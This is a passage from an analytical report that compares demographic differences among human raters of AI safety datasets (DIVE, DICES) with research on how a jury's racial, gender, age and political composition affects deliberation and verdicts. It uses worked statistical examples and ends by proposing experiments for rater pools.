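Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups rate the same image. The numbers are invented but produce a gap similar to the one between women and men in DIVE.

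| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 580 | 180 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 0.8 |

With groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.2 less than once in a thousand tries. Yet the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. If you pick one person at random from each group, the person from Group A gives the higher score 37% of the time, the person from Group B does 28% of the time, and they tie the other 35%.

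Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 1.50 within Group A and 1.26 within Group B, or 1.38 on average. Each group's mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean of 0.9, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is 1.39, and the difference between the groups accounts for only 0.7% of it.

In Group A, 30% of people give the image a score of 2 or more, and in Group B 24% do. The best guess about any one person in either group is therefore that they won't. That guess is right for 73% of the 2,000 people, and knowing which group each person belongs to doesn't make it more accurate.

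The same gap can still change a label. A developer who labels an image unsafe when its average score exceeds 0.9 will label this one unsafe if the raters come from Group A and safe if they come from Group B.

A small average gap can also hide large gaps on a few images. An average gap of 0.2 points across 1,000 images could mean a gap of 0.2 on every image, or a gap of 2 on 100 images and none on the other 900.

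### How much members of a group agree with one another

Raters in DIVE often disagreed with members of their own group. Rastogi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.24 across the whole pool, 0.27 among White raters, and 0.25 between White raters and everyone else. Men agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with women.

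Some of this disagreement comes from people noticing different things. Wang and colleagues found that raters sometimes judged the prompt as well as the image, and that they interpreted technical flaws differently. One rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Another, looking at a different image, called it "not harmful at all" because the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". These differences have no obvious connection with ethnicity or gender.

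Raters who share both race and age group can agree with one another more than raters who share only one of these. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, while Gen Z Black raters scored 1.38, Millennial Black raters 1.29, and Gen X Black raters 1.06. Among groups defined by one or two characteristics, only the results for Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters remained statistically significant after correction for the number of groups tested. Gen Z raters as a whole scored 1.04, so an analysis of that generation alone would have missed the stronger agreement among its Black raters.

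Gen X Latinx and Gen X East Asian raters, by contrast, both scored 0.83, which means they agreed less with one another than with the rest of the pool. Even Gen Z Black raters, who had the highest internal agreement of these groups, reached only 0.33, so in any of these groups one member's judgment poorly predicts another's.

### Conversations with chatbots

Demographics seem to predict even less in DICES-350, whose raters judged conversations with chatbots. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four other datasets using ridge regression, which estimates how far each characteristic of a rater shifts the rating while limiting extreme estimates. The largest coefficient for DICES-350 was 0.56, for race. In the other datasets, the largest coefficient ranged from 1.35, for age in ratings of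 offensiveness, to 2.53, for age in ratings of how doctors communicate with patients.

These coefficients allow only a rough comparison, because the datasets use different scales and each figure is the largest of several. A second result is consistent with them, though. Xu and colleagues built a model that uses raters' demographics to predict their individual ratings. It did especially well on three datasets where raters disagreed a lot, but on DICES an ordinary language model trained for the task did better.

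Raters in DICES agreed with each other as much as raters in DIVE did (0.24 in both), but demographics explained little of their disagreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that judgments of harm in conversations are too complex for demographics to predict well. The pool may also have been too small to show a pattern like the one among younger Black raters. Its 123 raters belonged to 48 combinations of demographic characteristics, an average of fewer than three people in each, compared with about 21 in DIVE.

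### Different judgments or different use of the scale

Suppose one rater gives three images harm scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. The second rater may see more harm in every image, or may see the same harm and choose higher numbers. If the developer counts 2 and above as unsafe, the first rater flags one image and the second flags two. If the developer instead asks which of two images is worse, both raters give the same answers, and a reward model trained on those comparisons would learn the same thing from each rater.

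Groups seem to use rating scales differently. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) found that some groups in DIVE favored the ends of the scale and others the middle. The way cases are presented also affects how people use a scale. In the punitive damages study, people who saw a case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of a scale with fixed ends, which blurred the distinction between mild and serious cases.

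Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tried to separate scale use from judgment. They compared each group's scores with a reference that marks every image safe or unsafe, and they ran two tests:

- **Steps.** Each higher score should make it more likely that the reference marks the image unsafe.
- **Separation.** Unsafe images should receive higher scores than safe ones.

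A group that gives every safe image a 0 and every unsafe image a random score from 1 to 4 would pass the second test perfectly. It would do badly on the first, because a score of 4 from that group indicates no more harm than a score of 1.

The researchers first used as their reference the labels of trained raters, who followed written guidelines. Latinx and East Asian groups agreed least with these labels on steps of severity, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. This suggests that they drew a similar line between safe and unsafe and differed mainly in how they graded severity.

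When the reference came from the rest of the pool, groups of Black raters did worst on both tests. They seem to have disagreed with other raters about which images were harmful, not just how high to score them. They did not stand out this way when the reference came from the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups that the pool as a whole tends to overlook.

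Both tests measure how far ratings are from a chosen reference, which may be wrong, so Mishra and colleagues warn against using low scores to exclude groups.

### Religion, politics and country

Mishra and colleagues also applied the tests to 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset, collected in 2021, includes the raters' religion, politics, age and sexuality, among other things. Mishra and colleagues found the most statistically significant effects for religion, age and sexuality. Even mildly religious raters were more likely than non-religious ones to give high toxicity scores.

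In the new analysis, which used the other raters as the reference, groups that considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups did worse on steps. Raters aged 18 to 24 matched the reference best, possibly because they better understood the slang and style of attack in the comments, which came from websites popular with their age group.

Political leaning was not among the three strongest influences in that dataset, but it may matter more for other material. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which raters' judgments differed systematically with their social and political attitudes. Political views also correlate with age and religion, so a pool balanced on age and religion may reflect some political differences even if raters' politics aren't measured.

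Differences between countries need separate evidence, because DIVE balanced its raters by ethnicity and not by country. Its South Asian group could include both a rater who grew up in India and one who grew up in Britain, and its results cannot show whether the two would judge a religious stereotype or a sexual image the same way.

### Which content divides people

DIVE's raters disagreed more about stereotypes than about sex or violence. To see how this would affect labels, Rastogi and colleagues simulated two small panels for each image, drawing five ratings at random from one group and five from everyone else. They then checked whether only one panel's average crossed the threshold for unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the panels split in the same direction in at least half of the runs.

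DIVE has 450 images of stereotypes and other bias. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of these images, about 6%, that panels of everyone else passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 that panels of non-White raters flagged. In each of DIVE's three categories, women's panels flagged 9 to 14 images that men's panels passed. These counts leave out images on which the panels split less consistently, but they suggest that most labels, even for stereotypes, would be the same whichever group the raters came from.

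The trained raters also differed most from the pool on stereotypes. They passed many images that the pool considered harmful, but were stricter than the pool on some violent images. Recognizing a stereotype often takes cultural knowledge. Wang and colleagues add that nudity is fairly easy to recognize, while stereotypes vary in how harmful they are, which leaves more room for judgment. A slur that its targets have reclaimed leaves even more room, since its meaning depends on who uses it.

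Judgments differed least when people ranked companies that had sold dangerous products, and when different age groups rated sexual or violent images. South Asian and Black raters, however, flagged several violent images that others did not flag. Gen Z raters flagged stereotypes more often than older raters did.

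## What changes when jurors sit in a mixed group

DIVE's raters scored individually, so the dataset cannot show whether people judge differently when they know who is judging with them. Mock jurors see one another from the start, so studies of them can test this. Supporters of mixed juries usually argue that minority members contribute experiences and opinions the others lack. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) tested whether White jurors also behave differently when they sit with Black jurors.

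### Twenty-nine juries and one trial

Sommers recruited 200 adults eligible for jury service in Washtenaw County, Michigan. About 60% were at the courthouse for jury duty, and the rest had answered newspaper advertisements. He formed 29 six-person juries, 14 of them all White and 15 with four White and two Black members. He chose two Black members instead of one because a person without an ally is more likely to keep quiet. Most groups also had a spare White juror, who recorded a private vote and left before the discussion.

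Everyone watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting two White victims. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face, though one described a scar like the defendant's. Semen and hair from the scene were consistent with his but did not match definitively, and the defense criticized the laboratory's methods. Before deliberating, the participants privately recorded a verdict and estimated how likely the defendant was to have committed the crime. They then had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

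### Votes before anyone spoke

| Jurors | Number | Voted guilty | Average estimate that he did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, in all-White groups | 99 | 50.5% | 69.3% |
| White, in mixed groups | 71 | 33.8% | 61.2% |
| Black, in mixed groups | 30 | 23.3% | 53.9% |

White jurors in mixed groups were 16.7 percentage points less likely to vote guilty, even though nobody had discussed the case yet. The size of this shift is uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 2 to 31 points.

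Mixed groups therefore had fewer guilty votes for two reasons: Black jurors voted guilty less often than White jurors in all-White groups, and so did the White jurors who sat with them. To separate the two, let w be the share of White jurors who vote guilty in all-White groups, w′ the share who do so in mixed groups, m the share of Black jurors who do so, and p the proportion of Black jurors in the mixed groups. The difference between mixed and all-White groups is then:

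p(m − w) + (1 − p)(w′ − w)

The first term, the effect of adding people who vote differently, is −8.1 points in Sommers's data. The second, the effect on White jurors of sitting in a mixed group, is −11.7 points. About 60% of the 19.8-point total difference therefore came from White jurors voting differently in mixed groups.

Nobody in the experiment judged the case alone, so it is unclear whether sitting in a mixed group made White jurors less willing to convict or sitting in an all-White group made them more willing. Sommers also cites a 1995 experiment by Kerr and colleagues in which merely expecting to serve on a racially mixed jury influenced people's judgments.

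### What the groups talked about

Mixed groups deliberated for an average of 50.7 minutes, compared with 38.5 minutes for all-White groups. The all-White groups were more evenly divided at the start, which would normally make them take longer to agree. When Sommers controlled for this initial split, the difference in length became statistically significant.

The mixed groups used the extra time to cover more of the evidence. Coders watched recordings of the discussions and checked which of 46 facts from the trial each group mentioned. Mixed groups mentioned 30.5 on average, compared with 25.9 for all-White groups. Mixed groups also made fewer factual errors about the case (4.14 compared with 7.28), even though they talked for longer.

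Sommers then calculated averages per juror, which show who was responsible for these differences.

| Average per juror | Black, mixed groups | White, mixed groups | White, all-White groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts the juror was first to mention | 4.70 | 5.27 | 4.32 |
| Factual errors | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| New race-related issues | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gaps noticed in the evidence | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

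Most of the advantage came from the four White members of each mixed group, who performed better than White jurors in all-White groups. This difference accounts for about 3.8 of the 4.6 additional facts and 1.9 of the 3.1 errors avoided. Black jurors contributed more to the discussion of race, where they raised the most new issues.

The mixed groups in Sommers's study made fewer errors than the other groups but seem to have been no better at correcting them. They left about 1.4 errors uncorrected per group, compared with 2.4, but in both kinds of group this was about a third of all errors. The figures therefore don't fully support Sommers's conclusion that mixed groups were more likely to correct errors.

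Jurors in mixed groups also objected less often when someone mentioned racism. The subject came up in five all-White groups, and each time at least one person objected that it was irrelevant. Nine mixed groups discussed racism, and someone objected in only two. In one all-White group, a man pointed out that the judge and prosecutor were White, and another told him, "Don't go there." In one mixed group, a White woman brought up police suspicion of Black men and asked the two Black jurors how often they ran into it. One replied that he had grown up with racial profiling.

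### Why White jurors may have changed

Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminds White jurors that they don't want to be prejudiced, which makes them examine the evidence more carefully. He did not measure this motive, so White jurors may instead have expected to justify themselves to people who might disagree, or wanted the approval of those around them.

Before the trial in this experiment, half of the groups filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had prejudices that might keep them from judging a Black defendant fairly. The other groups answered questions of similar length that did not mention race. Of the people who answered the questions about race, 34.4% voted guilty, compared with 47.1% of the others.

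A reminder about prejudice can therefore change votes, which supports Sommers's explanation. But if sitting in a mixed group affected jurors only by reminding them about prejudice, it should have had less effect on those who had just answered questions about their own prejudice. Sommers found no significantly smaller effect among them, though 29 groups are too few to rule one out.

The experiment cannot show whether mixed juries reach different verdicts, because only one jury, which was all White, convicted. Sixteen acquitted and 12 failed to agree within the hour. In private votes, White jurors chose guilty less often in mixed groups, but this does not show that they judged the case better. A reluctance to convict can be an overcorrection, as Sommers acknowledges.

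The findings about discussion also rest on only 29 conversations about one trial in one county. The coders did not know what Sommers expected to find about racial composition, but they could see who was in each group, which may have influenced their scoring. The defendant was Black and the victims were White. White jurors might not have the same reason to worry about prejudice when judging a White defendant.

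### Later experiments

In a study published in 2022, Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera tested whether better discussion leads to better verdicts. According to Bergold's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 433 Black and White community members deliberated in groups of four to seven. Some groups saw a strong case against the defendant and others saw a weak one. A jury that uses the evidence well should convict more often when the case is strong, so the researchers had a standard for judging verdicts, which most jury studies lack.

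Members of mixed juries reasoned at a more advanced level. The coders gave credit to a juror who pointed out a discrepancy in the defense's account, but not for repeating that the defendant "resisted going out". Yet the verdicts of both kinds of jury followed the strength of the evidence, and mixed juries were no better at telling a strong case from a weak one, possibly because the difference between the two cases was plain enough for any group to notice.

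Bergold's dissertation on the same research, *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations* (2017), reports that minority jurors also made more and better contributions in mixed juries than in uniform ones. Sommers had no all-Black juries, so he could not test this. Bergold's result makes it less likely that the benefit comes only from White jurors' fear of looking prejudiced.

In a second experiment, the researchers created the differences between jurors. A racially diverse sample of 329 students played a game with Monopoly money that left some of them feeling richer and more powerful than others. Juries that mixed the two kinds of player reasoned better than juries with only one kind. The players had acquired their status minutes earlier, so differences in life experience are unlikely to explain the result. Mixed juries were also more likely to acquit than juries with only the poorer,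 less powerful players.

In *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, Peter-Hagene (2019) studied White jurors and varied the race of the defendant and of two people on each six-person jury who were secretly working with the researcher. These two were either both White or both Black. There was reason to expect jurors to perform worse in mixed groups. In *Cognitive Depletion and Motivation to Avoid Prejudice During Jury Deliberation*, which described the planned research, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2015) noted that people often do worse on memory and decision tasks after dealing with someone of another race, partly because they worry about seeming prejudiced.

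Jurors in the mixed groups were more mentally tired afterward, but their tiredness was unrelated to how well they deliberated. As in Sommers's study, mixed juries discussed more case facts than all-White juries when the defendant was Black. The difference was not significant when the defendant was White. This fits the idea that a mixed group matters most when jurors are thinking about prejudice. But a significant result for one defendant and a nonsignificant one for the other don't prove that the effect differed. Bergold and Kovera's game also produced a similar benefit even though its two kinds of player did not differ by race.

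Peter-Hagene did not clearly replicate Sommers's finding about private votes. Jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one, both before and after deliberation, whatever the jury's racial composition. If sitting with Black jurors makes White jurors more lenient toward a Black defendant in particular, this difference should have been larger in the mixed groups.

Lynch and Laguna (2024), in *Police talk in the jury room*, analyzed a much larger set of deliberations. In Southern California, 822 people in 144 groups judged a man accused of conspiring to sell heroin, and the researchers had usable recordings of 117 discussions. Groups with at least one Black member acquitted 71% of the time, compared with 51% for groups without one. Groups with a Black member also criticized a highway patrol officer's testimony about twice as often.

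Minority jurors played a larger role in these results than in Sommers's. Lynch and Laguna closely read 50 discussions that moved toward acquittal and included criticism of the police. The officer had testified that the defendant seemed nervous and had his license and registration ready. Jurors who were not White, most often Black jurors, were always the first to question this part of the testimony, typically by drawing on their own experience of traffic stops.

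The gap in acquittals does not show how much sitting in a mixed group changed jurors' votes. *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021), an earlier article on the same juries, found that jurors' own race predicted their verdicts, so part of the gap must reflect jurors of different races voting differently. The researchers also did not assign people to groups by race. The groups met in two counties with different populations, and those with Black members may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most groups without a Black member were not all White, so the comparison differs from Sommers's.

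None of these studies repeats Sommers's experiment exactly, but three research teams found in different ways that mixed groups discuss evidence more thoroughly, which makes that effect fairly likely. The evidence that sitting in a mixed group changes jurors' private judgments is weaker, and better discussion doesn't reliably change the outcome. JOP Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes another large experiment, in which mixed juries changed their members' private opinions but not the juries' verdicts.

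### Raters who never meet

Crowd workers usually do their tasks alone. If they know nothing about one another, w′ equals w, so the second term of the formula, the effect of others' company, is zero. Adding a minority of disabled raters to such a pool changes only the mix of votes.

In an invented example, 20% of nondisabled raters and 60% of disabled raters call the "inspiration" remark harmful. If disabled raters make up 30% of the pool, 32% of all raters call it harmful. Now suppose nondisabled raters think harder about the remark when they know they are working with disabled people, and 35% of them call it harmful. The overall figure rises to 42.5%. A developer who treats a mixed pool as equivalent to a mixed group could miss this difference.

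Some datasets recruit raters from particular communities, which lets researchers compare how members and nonmembers vote. One example is *ModelCitizens* (2025), which covers online posts about eight groups. To learn whether people also vote differently depending on who is rating alongside them, researchers would have to vary what raters know about one another. DIVE asked its raters to predict how others would react to an image, but did not vary who those others were.

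The closest evidence comes from *Racially Diverse Juries Promote Self-Monitoring Efforts During Jury Deliberation* (Stevenson, Lytle and colleagues, 2017), in which mock jurors explained their preferred verdict online to a jury they never met. They were led to believe that the jury was either all White or racially mixed. Those who thought it was mixed wrote fewer words but took longer to write them. They also used fewer words about other people and more words such as "I" and "me", which Stevenson and colleagues interpret as signs of anxiety and self-monitoring.

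People's beliefs about their audience can therefore change how they write, even without any discussion. But they may not change their judgment, since the study measured only how people explained a verdict, not whether they chose a different one. The shorter answers could be a drawback for a developer who wants raters to give reasons.

Information about other workers can affect ordinary labeling work too. Huang and Fu's *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency* describes an experiment in which workers produced more image labels when they could compare theirs with another worker's, and still more when the two also shared demographic information with each other. But labeling pictures raises few questions of prejudice, and the number of labels is a poor measure of how carefully workers chose them.

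Developers could also let raters talk to each other. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had crowd workers label images, read distorted text or transcribe audio. In the first session, some worked alone, while others answered alone, then discussed the task with a partner for two minutes and revised their answers. On all three tasks, the people who could talk did better work in that session, but they did no better than the others in the next one, when everyone worked alone. If the same is true of harm ratings, raters would need to discuss every item whose label the developer wants to improve. However, Ho and Yin's tasks had right answers, and they did not choose pairs to mix people from different backgrounds.

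We know of no experiment in which researchers told harm raters who else would judge the same items or see their ratings, and then measured whether the ratings changed. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide nondisabled raters into three groups, telling the first that wheelchair users will read their ratings and reasons, the second that nondisabled people will read them, and the third nothing about readers. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the readers' identity matters, and comparing the last two would show the effect of being told that anyone will read the ratings.

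About 135 raters in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the shift in private votes that Sommers found, even if each rater made only one yes-or-no judgment. An effect half that size would take about 550 raters per set. The researchers would also need separate ratings from wheelchair users, because raters anxious not to seem prejudiced may start flagging remarks that wheelchair users consider harmless.

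## What court records show about jury composition and verdicts

Court records cover hundreds of real trials, while most of the mock-jury experiments used a single simulated one. But the records are harder to interpret because lawyers questioned the jurors and removed some of them with the particular case in mind.

### Why comparing seated juries misleads

Suppose older juries in some court convict in 95% of strong cases and 65% of weak ones, while younger juries convict in 85% and 55%. Older juries are then 10 percentage points more likely to convict in both kinds of case. Now suppose prosecutors work hardest to keep older jurors when their evidence is weak, so two-thirds of the cases older juries hear are weak and two-thirds of the cases younger juries hear are strong. Both kinds of jury then convict 75% of the time, and comparing their overall conviction rates would wrongly suggest that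 age makes no difference.

The economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson avoid this problem by comparing jury pools before lawyers remove anyone. They studied felony trials in two Florida counties, Lake and Sarasota, where a computer program picked names at random from driver's license records and later assigned those who reported for duty to courtrooms. The program had no information about the cases, so chance decided whether a defendant faced an older or a younger pool, and whether the pool had any Black members. In Kreeger's *Q&A with Patrick Bayer*, published in Duke University's student newspaper, Bayer compares this random assignment to a clinical trial in which chance decides who gets the drug.

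If jury pools were assigned to cases at random, a pool's make-up should be unrelated to the defendant or the charges. *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) tested 48 such relationships. Three were statistically significant at the 10% level, fewer than the five or so expected by chance.

### Race in two Florida counties

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010; journal version 2012) applied this method to more than 700 trials held between 2000 and 2010. When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of White ones, a gap the paper puts at 16 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member.

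The estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the number of trials, the defendants' races and the average make-up of the jury pools puts the standard error of the change in the gap at about 7 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 30 points.

The effect is also large for so small a change in the pool. Pools averaged 27 people, about 4% of them Black, and only six jurors sat on each jury. If jurors had been chosen from the pool at random, 78% of all juries would have had no Black juror. Even among juries drawn from pools with at least one Black member, only about a third would have included a Black juror. Bayer told Kreeger that many of these juries were still all White, and that the size of the effect surprised him.

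If those all-White juries had behaved like juries from all-White pools, the whole change would have to come from the remaining third of trials, where the gap would have to shift by nearly 50 percentage points. Juries with a Black member would have to convict White defendants about 33 points more often than Black defendants, which is hard to believe. Either the true effect is smaller than the estimate, or people in the pool can affect a verdict without sitting on the jury.

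They could do so by changing which other people the lawyers remove. In these trials, each side usually had six peremptory strikes. A prosecutor might want to remove a Black man and six people who distrust the police. If the prosecutor strikes the Black man, one of the six stays and may end up on the jury. If the Black man had never been in the pool, the prosecutor could have struck all six. The jury may be all White in both cases but have different members.

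In Lake County, by contrast, Anwar and colleagues found that both prosecutors and defense lawyers struck Black pool members less often than White ones, perhaps because they feared accusations of discrimination. This also changes who sits on the jury, because a lawyer who avoids striking one person can strike someone else instead. Black pool members may also have influenced others through their answers during questioning or, as Sommers's experiment suggests, just by being in the room. The records can't separate these explanations.

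### Older and younger pools

Anwar and colleagues used the same Florida trials to study age. Juries convicted 79% of defendants on at least one charge when the jury pool's average age was 50 or more, and 68% when it was lower. When the researchers compared seated juries directly, the relationship between age and conviction was weak and not statistically significant, much as in the invented court above. Defense lawyers tended to strike older people and prosecutors younger ones.

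To estimate the effect of the jurors who actually sat, the researchers used the pool's age as what economists call an instrument, a source of chance variation in the thing they wanted to study. In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

effect of seated jurors' age = (change in conviction rate per year of pool age) / (change in seated jurors' age per year of pool age)

Each extra year in the pool's average age raised the conviction rate by about 1 percentage point and the seated jury's average age by 0.94 years. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an increase of about 1 point in the conviction rate for each extra year in the jury's average age. Comparing pools above and below 50 gives about 2.5 points per year, so the size of the effect depends on which pools the researchers compare. The division also assumes that a pool's age affects the verdict only through the seated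 jurors' age. That assumption fails if unseated pool members matter in other ways, as the results on race suggest they might.

The effect of the pool's age also differed between men and women, but was similar for Black and White defendants. With an older pool, the conviction rate rose from 66% to 79% for men but fell from 95% to 71% for women. Only about 60 of the defendants were women, so the result for women is tentative.

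Age may be a proxy for political views. In national surveys the researchers analyzed, older Americans were more likely to call themselves conservative, support the death penalty and think that courts treat criminals too leniently. A court that balanced its juries by age might therefore also balance them by politics.

### The first women on London juries

Researchers can also avoid the effect of lawyers' choice of jurors by studying a change in the law. A 1919 act opened jury service in England to women from January 1921. *A Jury of Her Peers* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2017) uses transcribed handwritten records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, for 1918 to 1926. No women sat on juries before 1921. By 1923, about 90% of juries had at least one woman, and the average jury of 12 had almost 2.5.

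The researchers compared conviction rates in the three years before and after the change. The basic estimates adjust for the court and the type of offense. The fuller ones also adjust for factors such as the victim's and defendant's sex, the number of charges, the length of the trial and whether the defendant had a lawyer.

| Type of case | Change in conviction rate, basic (standard error) | Change in conviction rate, fuller (standard error) |
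|---|---|---|
| All | +0.1 points (2.5) | −1.9 points (2.5) |
| Sex offenses | +17.5 (6.3) | +16.1 (6.7) |
| Violent offenses | −6.6 (4.2) | −9.7 (4.4) |
| Property offenses | −4.7 (4.7) | −12.6 (4.7) |
| Other offenses | −4.4 (5.0) | −4.7 (5.3) |

Overall, the reform made no detectable difference to convictions, and the standard error makes an average effect of much more than 5 points in either direction unlikely. But the average combines a large rise in convictions for sex offenses with falls for violent and property offenses. The falls are less certain because they are statistically significant only in the fuller estimates.

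Before the reform, juries in violent cases convicted about equally often whether the victim was male or female. Afterward, their conviction rate was 20 percentage points higher when the victim was female.

Other changes in the 1920s could have produced these results, but the number of women on juries gives some reason to think that the reform was responsible. Women served on juries in fewer than 20% of sex-offense trials in 1921, but by 1923 they served in them about as often as in other trials. The estimated rise in convictions for sex offenses also grew, from 6 points in 1921 to 19 in 1922 and 33 in 1923. A gradual change in public attitudes could also have produced this pattern.

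The researchers also used the fact that the court often kept one jury for several trials in a row. Lawyers had less opportunity to shape a jury carried over from an earlier case, and the number of women on such juries was unrelated to the victim's sex in violent cases. Among these juries too, those with more women were more likely to convict in violent cases when the victim was a woman than when the victim was a man.

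As in Florida, the effect seems too large to come only from the new jurors' votes. Over the whole period after the reform, women sat in 56% of rape trials and 27% of trials for other sex offenses. If only the juries with women had changed, their conviction rate would have had to rise by roughly 30 to 60 percentage points to produce the 16-point rise. Anwar and colleagues point out that all-male juries may have changed too. A judge who asked for an all-male jury signaled that the case was sensitive, and newspapers covered the "great experiment" of women jurors heavily.

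By contrast, Anwar and colleagues report that Baldwin and McConville (1979) studied 500 trials in Birmingham, England, and found no evidence that a jury's composition, including its sex ratio, affected its verdicts. American studies that surveyed jurors after real trials have mostly found little or no effect of jurors' sex. These results may not conflict with the London study. Modern juries usually have similar numbers of men and women, so researchers can compare juries that have five women with juries that have seven, but can rarely compare juries that have none with juries that have two. Opposite effects in different kinds of case can also cancel out in an average over all trials.

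### Politics in Sweden and neighborhoods in Texas

In Sweden, researchers can study the people who decide a case rather than the pool they were drawn from. One professional judge and three lay judges hear each case that could lead to prison, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*. The lay judges volunteer, and political parties nominate them for four-year terms in proportion to each party's local representation. They are therefore not a random sample of the public, but the Gothenburg District Court assigns them to cases at random.

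*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) used the random assignment of lay judges to measure how their party affects convictions. Lay judges from the far-left, feminist party Vänster markedly increased convictions in cases with a female victim. Those from the nationalist Sweden Democrats substantially increased convictions of young defendants and of defendants with distinctly Arabic-sounding names. Lay judges from both parties also drew the votes of more centrist colleagues toward their own position. Some lay judges joined the majority when their vote could not affect the outcome, so the recorded votes understate how much they disagreed.

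The largest estimates come from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, studied about 300,000 people who reported for jury duty between 2005 and 2012. The court did not record their race, but it did record their zip codes. The researchers calculated a representation ratio for each of 129 zip codes:

representation ratio = share of jury pool members from the zip code / share of the county's adults who live there

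Each zip code's ratio is its share of jury pool members divided by its share of adults, so a zip code with 2% of the adults and 1% of the pool members has a ratio of 0.5. A quarter of the zip codes had ratios below 0.61, and another quarter were above 1.39. Residents of wealthy, mostly White neighborhoods were overrepresented. Most of the imbalance was already in the pools before lawyers removed anyone.

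The researchers used chance differences between jury pools of about 65 people to study the effect on trials. They focused on 734 trials in which the defendant could receive a life sentence and had chosen to let the jury set the punishment. Defendants made this choice before seeing the pool, so its makeup could not have influenced them. An earlier version of the paper, by Hjalmarsson, Bayer and Anwar (2021), reports 168 checks for a link between pools and cases. Five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance.

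Black defendants were more likely to be found guilty, and received longer sentences, when more of the jury pool came from overrepresented neighborhoods. The researchers then simulated juries drawn from every neighborhood in proportion to its population. They estimate such juries would cut Black defendants' median sentence by 50% and their probability of a life sentence by 67%.

The simulation assumes that the additional jurors would vote like their neighbors who already report for duty, but people who ignore a summons may hold different views. If the roughly 430 Black defendants received life sentences at the sample's average rate of 15%, the simulation also rests on only about 65 such sentences. Finally, zip codes can't show whose votes mattered. The juries may have become more lenient because they had more Black members, or because people of any race who live in mixed neighborhoods judge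 Black defendants differently.

### Changing a verdict and improving it

These studies make it fairly certain that composition changes some real verdicts. The evidence is strongest for particular kinds of case, such as those with a Black defendant or a female victim, though most of it comes from one research team. It doesn't show which verdicts were correct. Let q be the share of defendants who are guilty, h the share of guilty defendants whom juries convict and f the share of innocent defendants whom they convict. Then:

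conviction rate = qh + (1 − q)f

Court records show only the conviction rate, not which defendants were guilty. Suppose that 80 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that juries convict 76 of them along with 5 of the 20 innocent ones, 81 in all. Juries with a different make-up convict 71. They may have acquitted those five innocent defendants and five more guilty ones, or they may have acquitted ten more guilty defendants and still convicted five innocent ones.

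Equal conviction rates for Black and White defendants would not show that juries were reaching the right verdicts either. If prosecutors brought weaker cases against Black defendants, accurate juries would convict them less often than White defendants. Bayer acknowledged in his interview with Kreeger that "we can't really say which juries are getting things right." He hoped to remove every mention of race from trial transcripts and ask people to assess the evidence, so that researchers could compare the verdicts with those assessments.

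The records do, however, show that some verdicts must be wrong. Because chance assigned the pools, 100 trials with older pools and 100 with younger ones should include about the same number of defendants whom a jury ought to convict. Yet the older pools lead to 79 convictions and the younger ones to 68. Whatever the correct number is, at least 11 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong. The records can't show whether the older or the younger pools produced more of the mistakes.

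The same reasoning applies to harm ratings if each answer has one correct label. Suppose a developer assigns answers at random to two groups of raters, and one group flags 30% as harmful while the other flags 24%. If the groups rate equal numbers of answers, at least six of every 200 labels must be wrong. But if the raters' role is to report what different communities find harmful, one of the roles Coyne describes, both groups may be right, in which case the difference reflects how their communities' views differ.

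### What a natural experiment with raters would need

Researchers can already give the same items to different groups of raters, as the DIVE team did, which no court can do with a trial. A natural experiment using a developer's ordinary records would instead test whether chance differences in who rates an item still change its final label after the developer has removed some raters and combined the remaining ratings.

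The developer would first have to assign items to raters at random. If raters could pick their own items, people who care about disability might choose the ones about it, and comparing ratings would be misleading in the same way as comparing seated juries. The records would also have to include everyone the developer offered an item to, even those who skipped it or whose ratings the developer later discarded. Researchers could then compare items by who was assigned to them, as Anwar and colleagues compared jury pools. The researchers would also need to know each rater's relevant characteristics, which companies may not collect or may have good reasons to keep private.

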